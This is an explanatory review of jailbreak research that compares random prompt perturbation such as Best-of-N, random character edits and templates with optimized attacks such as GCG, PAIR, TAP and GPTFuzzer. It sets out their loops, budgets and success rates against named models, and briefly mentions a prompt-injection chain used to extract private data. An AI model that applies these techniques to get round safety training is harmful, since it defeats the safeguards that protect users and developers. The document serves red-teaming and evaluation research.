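# When Random Perturbation Finds More Safety Failures Than Optimized Attacks

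## Background: attacks on language models, fuzz testing and how both are scored

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find inputs on which its safety measures fail, so that the failures can be fixed. People can do this by hand, but a model accepts far more inputs than any team could try, so programs now do much of the work. These programs search in broadly two ways. An undirected perturbation is a random change to an input, made without using the model's internals or the results of earlier attempts. An optimized attack chooses its next input using gradients, scores or earlier answers. Because an optimized attack uses more information, it should find more failures, and it often does, but in some comparisons the random method finds more. Software testers, who call their random method fuzz testing, were weighing the same choice long before chatbots existed.

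### Refusals, jailbreaks and chance

A large language model first learns from a vast quantity of internet text, some of it objectionable. Its developers then train it further, commonly on people's ratings of its answers, to respond the way the developers want. This training often instills what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Such models mostly decline harmful requests that are asked plainly. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested five commercial models on 388 harmful requests with no attack attached. No model complied with more than 8% of them, and three complied with none. But the later training is applied to a model that can already produce harmful text, and a tendency to refuse requests in one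 wording may not carry over to another. Many products therefore add further layers, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) or separate filters for inputs and outputs.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its training taught it to refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the task formally. Take a target model LLM, a harmful goal G, and a function JUDGE that decides whether an answer fulfils the goal. The attacker has to

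find a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where P may be any sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The definition leaves open how to look for P. Calculus, conversation and blind luck are all admissible, which is why one can compare them at all.

Luck enters in a second way, because the same prompt can receive different answers. A model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one. An answer R made of tokens r₁, r₂, … therefore has the probability

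q(R | P) = q(r₁ | P) × q(r₂ | P, r₁) × q(r₃ | P, r₁, r₂) × …

and a second draw can take a different path from the first token onwards. The opening matters a good deal here: Zou and colleagues found that a model which has begun by agreeing tends to go on and comply. A setting called temperature controls how much chance there is in the draw. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so that repeating a prompt gives more or less the same answer, while at temperature 1 it draws from the model's probabilities as they stand.

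In this report, an attempt consists of sending one input to the target and scoring one answer. The hit rate is the probability that one attempt produces a failure on a given request. When the temperature is above 0, even an unaltered prompt can have a hit rate strictly between 0 and 1.

### The attacks that recur

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the standard example of an attack that uses a model's internals. Zou and colleagues append a short run of tokens to the request and improve this suffix step by step to minimize −log p(opening | prompt), where the opening is a phrase that agrees to the request. At each step, GCG uses the gradient of that loss to pick promising replacements for each token, computes the exact loss for a few hundred of them, and keeps the best. This requires the model's weights, so an attacker can use it against a closed model only with suffixes found on open ones.

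Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) doesn't need access to the target model's weights. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) use a second language model, the attacker, to write a prompt. The target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses the prompt, answer and score to write a new prompt. They ran thirty such conversations of at most three rounds each, for a maximum of ninety queries per request. They compared this with roughly 256,000 queries for GCG, nearly all of which test a candidate suffix without generating a full answer.

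Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR's single chain into a tree. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes several variants in each round, an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the best-scoring of the rest are used to start the next round. Against GPT-4-Turbo, writing only one variant per round cut the success rate from 84% to 48%, and leaving out the pruning nearly doubled the number of queries.

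Fixed templates involve no search. Someone writes a frame once, such as a role-play scenario, and the attacker inserts any request into it. A set of eight templates, each tried once at temperature 0, gives only eight attempts per request. Random edits to the wording give an unlimited number, and in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeat them until one version of the request gets a harmful answer.

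### Requests, judges and success rates

To compare attacks, researchers need a common list of things a model should refuse. Zou and colleagues published AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. Mazeika and colleagues drew on the usage policies of four AI companies to write HarmBench's 510 requests, 110 of which include an image. Its 200 "standard" requests, short texts that stand on their own, matter most here because several of the comparisons between random and guided attacks use some or all of them. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories, but 45 of them come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition, so a result that holds on two of these lists is somewhat weaker confirmation than if the lists didn't overlap.

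The judge is the model or person who decides whether an answer counts as a failure. Early work often used string matching, which counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases. Most recent work gives the request and answer to another language model, which decides whether the attack succeeded.

From the verdicts comes the attack success rate, or ASR, and here usage diverges. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the percentage of test cases that elicit the behavior, with the target set to answer deterministically. Each prompt then gets a single answer and repetition plays no part. Other researchers allow many attempts per request and ask whether any of them worked. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give the definition that suits a comparison of search methods. For a list of n requests, let sᵢ(N) be 1 if at least one of the first N attempts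 on request i succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Then

ASR@N = (s₁(N) + s₂(N) + … + sₙ(N)) / n,

the share of requests that fall within N attempts. ASR@1 is the familiar one-shot figure. As N grows, ASR@N can only rise or stay level.

The GCG results show how much N matters. The best single suffix broke GPT-4 on 34.5% of requests. When Zou and colleagues tried four suffixes on each request and counted it as broken if any one worked, the figure rose to 46.9%, although no individual suffix had improved. For PaLM-2, a Google model that they ran at temperature 0.9, they drew eight answers to each prompt and again counted any success, so the PaLM-2 figures are based on eight draws per prompt and the GPT-4 figures beside them on one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that anyone can raise the success rate of any jailbreak by repeating it on a target that samples its answers. A success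 rate reported without its N is therefore nearly meaningless for ranking attacks.

### Fuzz testing

Fuzz testing feeds random input to a program and checks whether the program breaks. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, recount how it began on a stormy night, when one of them was working from home over a dial-up line. Rain on the phone lines put stray characters into the commands, which crashed basic programs of the UNIX operating system. The crashes surprised them, though the noise did not. Their study appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in December 1990, and IFIP Working Group 10.4's *Miller, Fredriksen, and So win the 2022 Jean-Claude Laprie Award* (2022) credits it with launching the field.

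The three researchers reproduced the effect of the storm with a generator called fuzz, which produces streams of random characters. They varied whether the stream contained unprintable control characters, whether it contained the null byte (the character with code zero), and whether it ran to 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters. A companion program sent the same kind of random input to editors and other interactive software as though someone were typing it. In all, they tested 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX, though on one version they had so far tested only a single command shell. After each run, a script looked for a core file, the dump of memory that UNIX leaves behind when a program terminates abnormally. They classified each run as a crash, a hang or a success, counting it as a success if the program stopped normally, without checking whether its output was correct.

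On the six versions that Miller and colleagues tested at length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung, including the two most popular screen editors of the day. On AIX, a commercial product that IBM had already tested, 12 of 49 utilities failed, and Miller and colleagues concluded that random input finds errors that conventional testing tends to miss. Most of the causes were mundane, such as a loop that writes past the end of an array because the programmer never expected so long a line. They cautioned that they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in a given program.

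Fuzz testing still finds failures. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) ran updated versions of the original tools on ten current Linux utilities and ten AI-written replacements. With 4,280 random inputs, they found seven crashes and four hangs.

Part of the reason is how fuzz testers decide that a program has failed. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the home page of Miller's project, counts a program as failed if it crashes or hangs and as passed otherwise, even if it quietly exits without doing anything sensible. This rule requires no knowledge of what the program is for, so it works equally well on an editor and a compiler, and a machine can apply it to thousands of runs overnight. Hangs are harder to judge. Shafique and colleagues had to examine them by hand, and found that one was a calculator computing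 an enormous exponentiation that it would eventually have finished, given enough memory.

Language models rarely crash when they fail. A harmful answer is ordinary text produced by software that is running normally, so someone has to read it and decide whether it does what the request asked. Chao and colleagues, who designed PAIR, point out that no list of phrases can identify every jailbreak. An answer may open with a refusal and then comply, or agree and then provide nothing useful. Three experts who labelled answers for JailbreakBench agreed about 95% of the time, and the best of six automatic judges disagreed with the experts' majority label on roughly one answer in eleven. Fuzz testers also have a broader search goal, because they accept any crash anywhere in the program, whereas a red-teamer working from a benchmark has to get the model to comply with a particular request.

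### The question as an inequality

Success rates alone are not enough to choose between methods, because some attempts take more computation than others. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine one model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another that complies only on the tenth. Both score 100% at ten attempts, although the second took ten times the effort. The computation per step varies even more widely between attacks. They count one answer from the target and one verdict from the judge for each step of an attack that picks templates at random. A step of PAIR adds a pass through the attacker model, and a step of GCG adds a gradient calculation and 128 trial evaluations of candidate suffixes.

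On a fixed budget, random perturbation finds more failures than a guided attack when guidance increases the resources used per attempt by a larger factor than it increases the hit rate. Suppose the budget covers 1,000 random attempts with a hit rate of 1%, for an expected ten hits. If each guided attempt uses ten times the resources and is four times as likely to succeed, the same budget covers 100 attempts at 4%, for an expected four hits. The guided attack's hit rate has to be averaged over the whole run, since the early attempts, made before the search has any results to guide it, are often the least successful.

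The unit used to measure an attack's effort matters as much as its hit rate. An evaluator who measures computing time has to include PAIR's attacker model and GCG's trial evaluations. If the evaluator counts only attempts on the target, a PAIR attempt counts the same as a random one, despite the attacker model's extra computation. Random perturbation can then win only if it has the higher hit rate, that is, if the guidance is leading the search away from the failures.

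## What makes an attack undirected

To use the inequality, an evaluator has to know which attacks are undirected and which are guided. An attack is guided if its choice of the next input depends on the target's internals or on earlier outcomes, and undirected otherwise. Names are unreliable here. One well-known attack called random search is guided, and so is one called a fuzzer. Another attack, which uses a language model to rewrite requests, is undirected, though it is usually listed among the sophisticated methods.

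Let b be the harmful request, r a supply of random numbers, w the target's weights, and hᵢ₋₁ the record of the target's earlier answers and their scores. The i-th input of an undirected attack is

aᵢ = f(b, i, r),

while for an optimized attack it is

aᵢ = f(b, i, r, hᵢ₋₁, w),

where f makes real use of at least one of the last two terms. In practice, someone running an undirected attack could write out every input before sending the first one, and could send them all at once. In an optimized attack that follows the target's answers, the fiftieth input doesn't exist until earlier answers have come back.

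Most undirected attacks, including the Best-of-N method of Hughes and colleagues, stop when they succeed. The result of each attempt therefore determines whether the attack tries another input, but not what that input contains.

### From repetition to random edits and templates

The least directed attack is to send the same prompt repeatedly and rely on randomness in the target's sampling. Hughes and colleagues used this as a control, sending each unedited request 500 times to separate the effect of their edits from that of repeated sampling.

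Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the clearest case of independent random edits in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They make 25 altered copies of each request. In some experiments they replace, insert or delete individual characters, with the number of edits equal to 5% of the request's length. In others they insert one random string 5% as long as the request. They choose every position and character independently and uniformly, without using the target's answers. By default the target runs at temperature 0, so all the variation comes from the edits.

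A random choice among human-written templates also passes as undirected. At each step of Ehghaghi and colleagues' template attack, the program draws one of eight templates regardless of how the last one fared. But the templates aren't random, since people wrote them with some idea of what works. A lot of searching can go into a template before anyone runs it. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tuned the rules in their template one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo to raise the template's success rate. With no further search, the finished template broke GPT-3.5 Turbo on all 50 test requests, GPT-4 Turbo on 28% of them, and GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B on none.

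The template is the last step of a search on GPT-3.5 Turbo when it is used against that model, but a fixed guess when it is used against Llama-3-8B. The test therefore has to count everything the attacker learned from the target, including before the official run began. A fair budget would include the queries used to learn it, but budgets rarely do. He and colleagues compare attacks by the number of calls to the target, and acknowledge that their count leaves out the work of developing templates by hand.

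### Random proposals with a memory

Andriushchenko and colleagues also add a suffix to their template and improve it by random search. The suffix starts with 25 tokens. In each iteration, the program changes a few neighboring tokens at a random position, then checks the log-probability that the target will begin its answer with a chosen word of agreement. It keeps the change if the log-probability has risen and otherwise restores the previous suffix. The search can run for up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts.

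Random search proposes changes at random, as Vega and colleagues do with their edits, but over a thousand iterations it uses the target's own probabilities to decide which changes to keep in the suffix. This makes it an optimized attack. On Llama-3-8B it raised the success rate from 0% with the template alone to 100%, and on Gemma-7B from 20% to 84%. On Llama-2-7B it reached only 50% until the program started each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request, which also uses earlier outcomes.

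Those jumps don't prove that selection caused them, since trying ten thousand random suffixes also gives an attack ten thousand chances to succeed. Cases where the signal was poor or missing are better evidence. GPT-4 Turbo returned different log-probabilities for the same query, even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and Andriushchenko and colleagues report that this noise made the search less effective. Anthropic's Claude models didn't expose log-probabilities, so the search couldn't run on them. An undirected attack doesn't use log-probabilities, so neither problem would have affected it.

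GCG also uses randomness. In the version that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran, it randomly draws 128 candidates at each step from the replacements that the gradient ranks highest. Nearly every method in this field has some random component, so the presence of randomness can't distinguish undirected attacks from optimized ones.

### A fuzzer that learns

GPTFuzzer, which Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GPTFUZZER*, has a name that recalls Miller's generator of random characters. Its actual model is AFL, a later software fuzzer that favors inputs likely to produce new program behavior. GPTFuzzer starts from a pool of 77 human-written jailbreak templates and repeats the following steps:

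1. It selects a template from the pool.
2. It has ChatGPT alter the template in one of five ways: write a new one in the same style, merge it with a second template, lengthen it, shorten it or rephrase it.
3. It inserts the harmful question and sends the result to the target.
4. A small classifier, which the researchers trained on answers they had labelled by hand, decides whether the target complied.
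5. If it did, the new template joins the pool. If not, the program discards it.

Outcomes enter at the last step, and again at the first, depending on the selection rule. One of the rules that Yu and colleagues tried gives each template the score

r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n the number of times the program has selected it, N the total number of iterations and c a constant. The first term favors templates that have worked and the second favors templates that the program has seldom tried. Their preferred rule arranges the templates in a family tree and uses a similar score to walk down it. It sometimes stops early, to give older templates another turn, and it reduces the reward for long lines of descent.

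With 50,000 queries against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template from the full method succeeded on 60 of 100 questions, and the best five together succeeded on 87. When the program selected templates at random, the best template succeeded on 37 and the best five on 55. The random variant still uses feedback, because its pool contains only the original templates and descendants that have succeeded at least once. The difference in results therefore measures only the benefit of using feedback to choose templates from that pool.

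Yu and colleagues also tested something closer to an undirected rewriter. They had ChatGPT rewrite the best human template five times, and the results were about as good as the human templates. They attribute this to a lack of variety and to rewriting that is "not guided by any feedback". They may be right, but comparing five rewrites with a search of 80,000 queries is a weak test of whether feedback matters.

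### Attacker models on both sides of the line

Whether an attack that uses a second language model belongs at the guided end depends on what that model receives. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same attacker model under two conditions, with 120 prompts per request in each. In one, the attacker wrote all 120 independently. In the other, it wrote them in rounds, and after each round the researchers adjusted a small set of added weights to make prompts like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Across four targets and three ways of writing prompts, the independent prompts succeeded on 55.9% of requests on average, and the updated attacker succeeded on 72.4%. The starting model and the number of prompts were the same, so the difference comes from the feedback.

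Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) made a similar comparison in *GPT-Red* without changing any weights. They had one attacker model try to make a target disobey its system instructions, either through independent attempts or through a sequence of attempts in which it could use the earlier results. For the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red, the system they then built, is about as directed as an attack can be. It tests drafts on the target, often has access to the target's token probabilities, and was trained in a very large run against many defending models.

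An attack can also meet the definition of an optimized attack but gain little from the optimization. PAIR and TAP both pass earlier answers to the attacker, yet they did far worse than independent draws in tests by Hu and colleagues. PAIR did much better with the same attacker model in tests by He and colleagues.

ReNeLLM is the hardest case to classify. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as finding the sequence of edits most likely to produce an answer that an evaluator judges harmful, and calls the algorithm's result an "optimized prompt". In each round, though, the program randomly picks one to six rewriting operations, such as paraphrasing or misspelling, and a language model carries them out in random order. After a judge checks that the rewritten request is still harmful, the program places it in one of three scenarios, also chosen at random,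 and sends it to the target. If the target refuses, the program discards the rewrite and starts again from the original request.

ReNeLLM carries no information about a refusal into the next round. Its judge examines each rewritten request before the target sees it, so the tester could prepare all the prompts in advance. The method is repeated sampling, much like Best-of-N, but from a better-designed distribution.

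### Cheap, simple and gradient-free

People who argue for random testing often treat four properties as interchangeable: needing little compute, being simple, using no gradients and being undirected. Vega and colleagues, for example, reason that random edits need no feedback or intricate search, and are therefore unsophisticated and take little compute. That is true of 25 edits, but 10,000 samples per request, the maximum that Hughes and colleagues allowed, take a fair amount of compute even though they are undirected. ReNeLLM is also undirected, but it is not simple and takes considerable compute. In a test that allowed 20 calls to the target, He and colleagues found that it also made nearly 19 calls to the attacker model per request.

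Andriushchenko and colleagues call their approach simple because it needs no gradients, second model or long conversation, but its random search is guided and may run for 10,000 iterations. They also call the approach adaptive, meaning that they tailor it to each target. An attack can be adaptive in this sense and still be undirected when it runs. Against Claude 2.0, for example, they used a feature that lets the user supply the start of the model's answer, and sampled up to ten answers, stopping if one complied.

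*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known statement that elaborate methods are unnecessary. It draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team, and its second lesson is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". The team found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. Gradient methods take a lot of computation and need access that most commercial products don't provide. The model is only one part of a product, and the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts.

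None of the examples from Bullwinkel and colleagues is random. In one, the team tried a variety of techniques on a model that accepts images, and found that it often followed instructions written on a picture after refusing the same instructions as text. In another, they used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions, planted instructions that made it write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote these prompts by hand, and each stage built on what the previous one had revealed, so by the test used here this is a search guided by a person. The team reports experience and gives no success rates for a controlled comparison. Even taken at face value, their lesson supports attacks without gradients but has no bearing on attacks without feedback.

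### How the sorting changes the answer

He and colleagues tested eleven attacks on five models, allowing up to 100 calls to the target model per request. They grouped the attacks by mechanism into templates, random sampling and attacks driven by a language model. The table keeps these groups and adds how each attack produces its next prompt. Template attacks stop when they run out of templates.

| Attack | Published group | How it produces the next prompt | Uses earlier outcomes | Average success rate |
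|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Language model | Random rewrites of the original request | No | 98.7% |
| CodeAttack | Template | Next of eight templates | No | 90.7% |
| CipherChat | Template | Next of five encodings | No | 88.5% |
| Best-of-N | Random sampling | Independent random edits | No | 81.3% |
| TAP | Language model | Variants of the best-scoring prompts | Yes | 70.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Language model | Strategies from an archive built during the attack | Yes | 65.9% |
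| AutoDAN-Turbo | Language model | Strategies matched to the target's answers | Yes | 61.7% |
| PAIR | Language model | Revision in light of the last answer | Yes | 60.8% |
| GPTFuzzer | Language model | Mutation of templates from a pool that keeps successes | Yes | 43.7% |
| AutoDAN | Language model | Recombination of the best-scoring prompts | Yes | 27.7% |
| DeepInception | Template | Next of eight templates | No | 24.1% |

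Using the published groups, He et al. report that Best-of-N, which samples randomly, beat every attack that uses a language model except ReNeLLM. Grouping the attacks by whether they use earlier outcomes removes this exception, because the four highest averages all belong to attacks that don't.

Chance alone does not explain this result. Three of those four attacks owe much of their success to a designer's templates, encodings or rewriting operations, and DeepInception, which is also undirected, comes last. Best-of-N, which involves the least design, beat all six guided attacks on average, but on GPT-4o it reached 54.5%, compared with 85.0% for TAP.

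The 20-call test, on five models including GPT-5, separates the effect of an attack's design from the effect of feedback more clearly. Best-of-N averaged 18.0%, TAP 39.2%, and ReCode 81.0%. ReCode, which He and colleagues built, combines a single rewrite, random edits and a template. Like Best-of-N, it doesn't use the target's earlier answers, so the widest gap among the three is between two undirected attacks. Guidance therefore wins at this budget if only Best-of-N counts as random, but loses if every attack without feedback does.

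Best-of-N and TAP differ both in the kind of prompt they propose and in whether earlier answers influence the next proposal. To isolate the effect of feedback, both attacks have to start from the same source of prompts, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Feedback raised the hit rate there by 9 to 23 percentage points in all twelve combinations of target and prompt-writing method. But they counted only the prompts that the attacker wrote, not the computation used to update its weights, so the result establishes only the hit-rate side of the inequality for that attack, not the computation side.

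## What random changes to a prompt achieve on their own

Feedback raised the hit rate for Hu and colleagues, but random edits can find many failures without it. In two studies from late 2024, Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request, mostly against leading commercial models, and Vega and colleagues made 25 attempts per request, mostly against small open ones. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so their success rates are now historical, but their controls still help separate the effect of editing a prompt from the effect of trying again.

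### Best-of-N jailbreaking

For each request, Best-of-N repeats a short loop:

1. The program makes a fresh random edit of the original request. For text, it shuffles letters inside words, changes capitalization at random and replaces an occasional character.
2. It sends the edited request to the target, which answers at temperature 1.
3. GPT-4o judges whether the answer is harmful.
4. The program stops if the answer is harmful. Otherwise it returns to the first step, until it reaches the limit.

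Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench's standard set and kept their edits light enough that a person could still read the requests. Even a good judge will make some mistakes over thousands of attempts, so they filtered out very short answers and answers that only restated the request, then read every remaining answer that the judge had flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even incomplete information.

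For models that accept images, the program drew the request as text in a random font, size, color and position, on a background of colored blocks. For audio, people read the requests aloud, and the program varied the speed, pitch and volume of the recordings and added background sounds.

| Model | Text, 100 attempts | Cost of 100 text attempts | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Audio, 7,200 attempts |
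|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | $3 | 95% | 67% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | $13 | 92% | 88% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $9 | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | $14 | 78% | 33% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | $22 | 64% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | $34 | 50% | 25% | 59% |

A single unedited request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The success rate rose with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law. More than half of the requests that eventually succeeded on the Claude and GPT models did so within the first 100 attempts, compared with less than a third on the Gemini models. Random changes still succeeded on 52% of requests to Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a form of retraining meant to interrupt the model when it starts to produce harmful text.

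The costs include running the judge, which accounted for about 95% of the total on the cheapest targets. Hughes and colleagues don't specify whether the total covers one request or all 159, so the figures are more useful for comparing the cost of testing different models than for estimating what an evaluator would pay.

### The edited prompt and the sampled answer

Each attempt involves chance twice, when the program edits the request and when the target samples its answer. Hughes and colleagues tried removing each source of chance in turn.

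To measure the effect of repetition without edits, the researchers sent each plain request 500 times at temperature 1. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 edited attempts succeeded on 24% of requests, about 3.5 times as many as repetition alone did. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one ratio was also 3.5 and the other was 22. It is unclear which model had which ratio, because the success rates given with them seem to be swapped when compared with the cost table. At temperature 0, repeating the plain request gained almost nothing.

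Best-of-N still worked on every model when the prompts were randomly edited but the temperature was set to 0 to remove the sampling. For text, the success rate fell by between 0.7% (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Random edits can therefore supply most of the variation that the attack needs.

A little probability theory shows what the edits contribute when the target also samples its answers. For one request, let p(a) be the probability that the target complies with the edited version a, and let p̄ be the average of p(a) over all the edits the program might draw. Each attempt uses a new, independent edit, so

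P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p̄)ᴺ.

The same formula applies to repeating the plain request b, with p(b) in place of p̄, so edits beat repetition exactly when p̄ is greater than p(b). At temperature 0, p(b) is essentially 0 or 1, so if the plain request fails once it will keep failing, and any edit that works is a gain. At temperature 1, repetition also gives the attacker new chances, so edits have to make compliance more likely on average to do better.

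Hughes and colleagues suggest that edits work by adding variance. This is a good explanation at temperature 0 but an incomplete one at temperature 1. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts on each of 100 HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1. Repeating the plain request succeeded on 52 of the 100. Paraphrases succeeded on 69 and Best-of-N's character edits on 89, although the two methods produced equally many distinct prompts. A fixed template that presents the request as a code-completion task succeeded on 95 without varying the prompt. The changes' effect on the hit rate mattered more than how much the prompts varied.

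In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues used this fixed template on a target at temperature 0, which removed both sources of chance. Their hundred attempts were therefore one attempt repeated a hundred times. The answers differed slightly because of how the software processed them in batches, and nothing looked wrong on inspection. To catch this problem, they recommend dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of attempts. A ratio far below 1 is a warning, although a filter that always returns the same refusal will also produce a low ratio.

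As another control, Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt 100 more times at temperature 1. On average, the prompts worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 0, most prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed. The researchers conclude that Best-of-N exploits randomness in the system and doesn't find reliable jailbreaks.

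The successful edits did not work by luck alone. If every edited version of a request were equally likely to work, one that had worked once would be no more likely to work again than a new one. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, half of the requests had still not succeeded after 250 attempts, yet successful prompts worked again nearly half the time. Easy requests, on which many edits work, explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. One more try at temperature 1 is a poor way for a developer to reproduce a reported failure, because even successful prompts failed more than half the time when repeated.

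Hughes and colleagues found no clear pattern among the edits that worked, and the target models couldn't describe any difference between successful and unsuccessful prompts. But requests that took many attempts on one model usually took many on another, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Twenty-five edits per request

Vega and colleagues wanted to know how much an attacker with almost no skill or computing power could achieve. They tested 17 models on the 450 requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 45 kinds of harmful or otherwise inappropriate request. The main experiments used temperature 0 (greedy decoding).

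The automatic judge could make a mistake on any of the 25 answers to each request. Three of the researchers therefore labelled a total of 1,220 sets of answers by hand and used the labels to choose a stricter rule for most kinds of edit. When the program had replaced characters, for example, at least three of the 25 answers had to comply for the attack to count as successful.

Under these rules, the most effective kind of edit added about 11 to 21 percentage points to the success rate on safety-trained models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families. The gains were similar on Mistral, Vicuna and Zephyr, which had no explicit safety training but still refused some requests. GPT-4o complied with 35% of the plain requests, and deleting characters raised that rate by 9 points.

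Scattered character edits worked better than a single inserted string. On Llama 3 8B, they added an average of 12 points, while inserted strings added 2. Vega and colleagues suggest that character edits break the request's own words into unfamiliar tokens, leaving text that is readable but unlike the examples used in safety training. A string inserted in one place leaves most of the request's tokens intact. Their test of stronger edits fits this explanation, since changing more characters usually increased the gain, while inserting longer strings made little difference.

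These gains come from comparing 25 edited attempts with one plain attempt. Separating the effect of the edits from that of the extra attempts also requires 25 plain attempts at a higher temperature, which Vega and colleagues ran. The table uses their results for replaced characters. Here a request counts as a success if any answer complied.

| Model | One plain attempt, temperature 0 | 25 plain attempts, temperature 1 | 25 edited attempts, temperature 0 | 25 edited attempts, temperature 1 |
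|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 26% | 40% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 45% | 49% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Phi 3 Small | 17% | 40% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47% | 77% | 80% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41% | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| Zephyr 7B | 86% | 98% | 99% | 98% |

On several models, most of the apparent benefit of editing comes from having 25 attempts. At temperature 1, edits clearly beat repeating the unedited prompt on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3, made little difference on Mistral and Zephyr, and did worse on Llama 3.1 and Vicuna. Even this comparison is biased toward the edits, because the any-answer rule produces false successes. When hand labels showed that none of the 25 answers to a request with replaced characters complied, the rule still counted a success about 20% of the time. Under the stricter rules, adding edits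 to sampling reduced the success rate in most cases.

The result for Llama 3.1 8B seems to conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, who found that edits far outperformed repetition on the same model. A likely reason is that the edits differed in strength. Vega and colleagues changed 5% of the characters, whereas Best-of-N scrambles many of the words and changes capitalization throughout. The two studies also used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

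Changes to the target model sometimes affected the success rate more than the choice of edit did. Vega and colleagues found that compressing Llama 3's weights to four bits raised the success rate by about 10 points, while retraining Mistral with circuit breakers lowered it by about 56. A version of Zephyr trained to resist GCG's suffixes also resisted long random suffixes, but short ones often still worked. This version also refused more harmless questions when they ended in a long random suffix.

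### The missing comparison with optimized attacks

In an appendix, Vega and colleagues compare their random edits with two other attacks on eight models, again counting any compliant answer as a success. They allowed PAIR 27 queries to the target, close to the 25 used for random edits. PAIR's success rate was between 97% and 100% on every model. The best kind of random edit had a lower rate than PAIR on all eight, ranging from 33% on Llama 3.1 8B to 99% on Zephyr. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a layered story, also got 25 attempts, each with a random setting and random numbers of characters and layers. It did better than the random edits on six models and worse on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

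PAIR therefore does better in this comparison if only calls to the target model count toward the budget. But it took 0.59 seconds per query on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.14 for random edits. In the time PAIR needed for 27 queries, an evaluator could have tried about 114 random edits, and Vega and colleagues didn't test how many requests would have succeeded with that many. They also caution that PAIR often softens a request to get it past the target, so an answer that the judge accepts may be less harmful than one obtained with random edits. They had no human labels for correcting PAIR's score.

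Hughes and colleagues compare Best-of-N with repetition and combine it with optimized prefixes, but they don't give a strong optimized attack the same budget. The two studies show that random edits find many failures that a single plain request would miss, but they can't show that random edits find more failures than a strong optimized attack for the same effort.

### Results on newer models

Later experiments on older models confirm that the method works. The 54.5% that He and colleagues got on GPT-4o is close to the 49% that Hughes and colleagues found with the same number of attempts, despite a different judge and temperature 0. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 98% on Llama 2 7B and 82% on Gemma 2 2B after 7,200 attempts with the original Best-of-N code. Retraining with a new safety method cut these figures to 14% and 12%, so training can make a model less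 susceptible to random edits.

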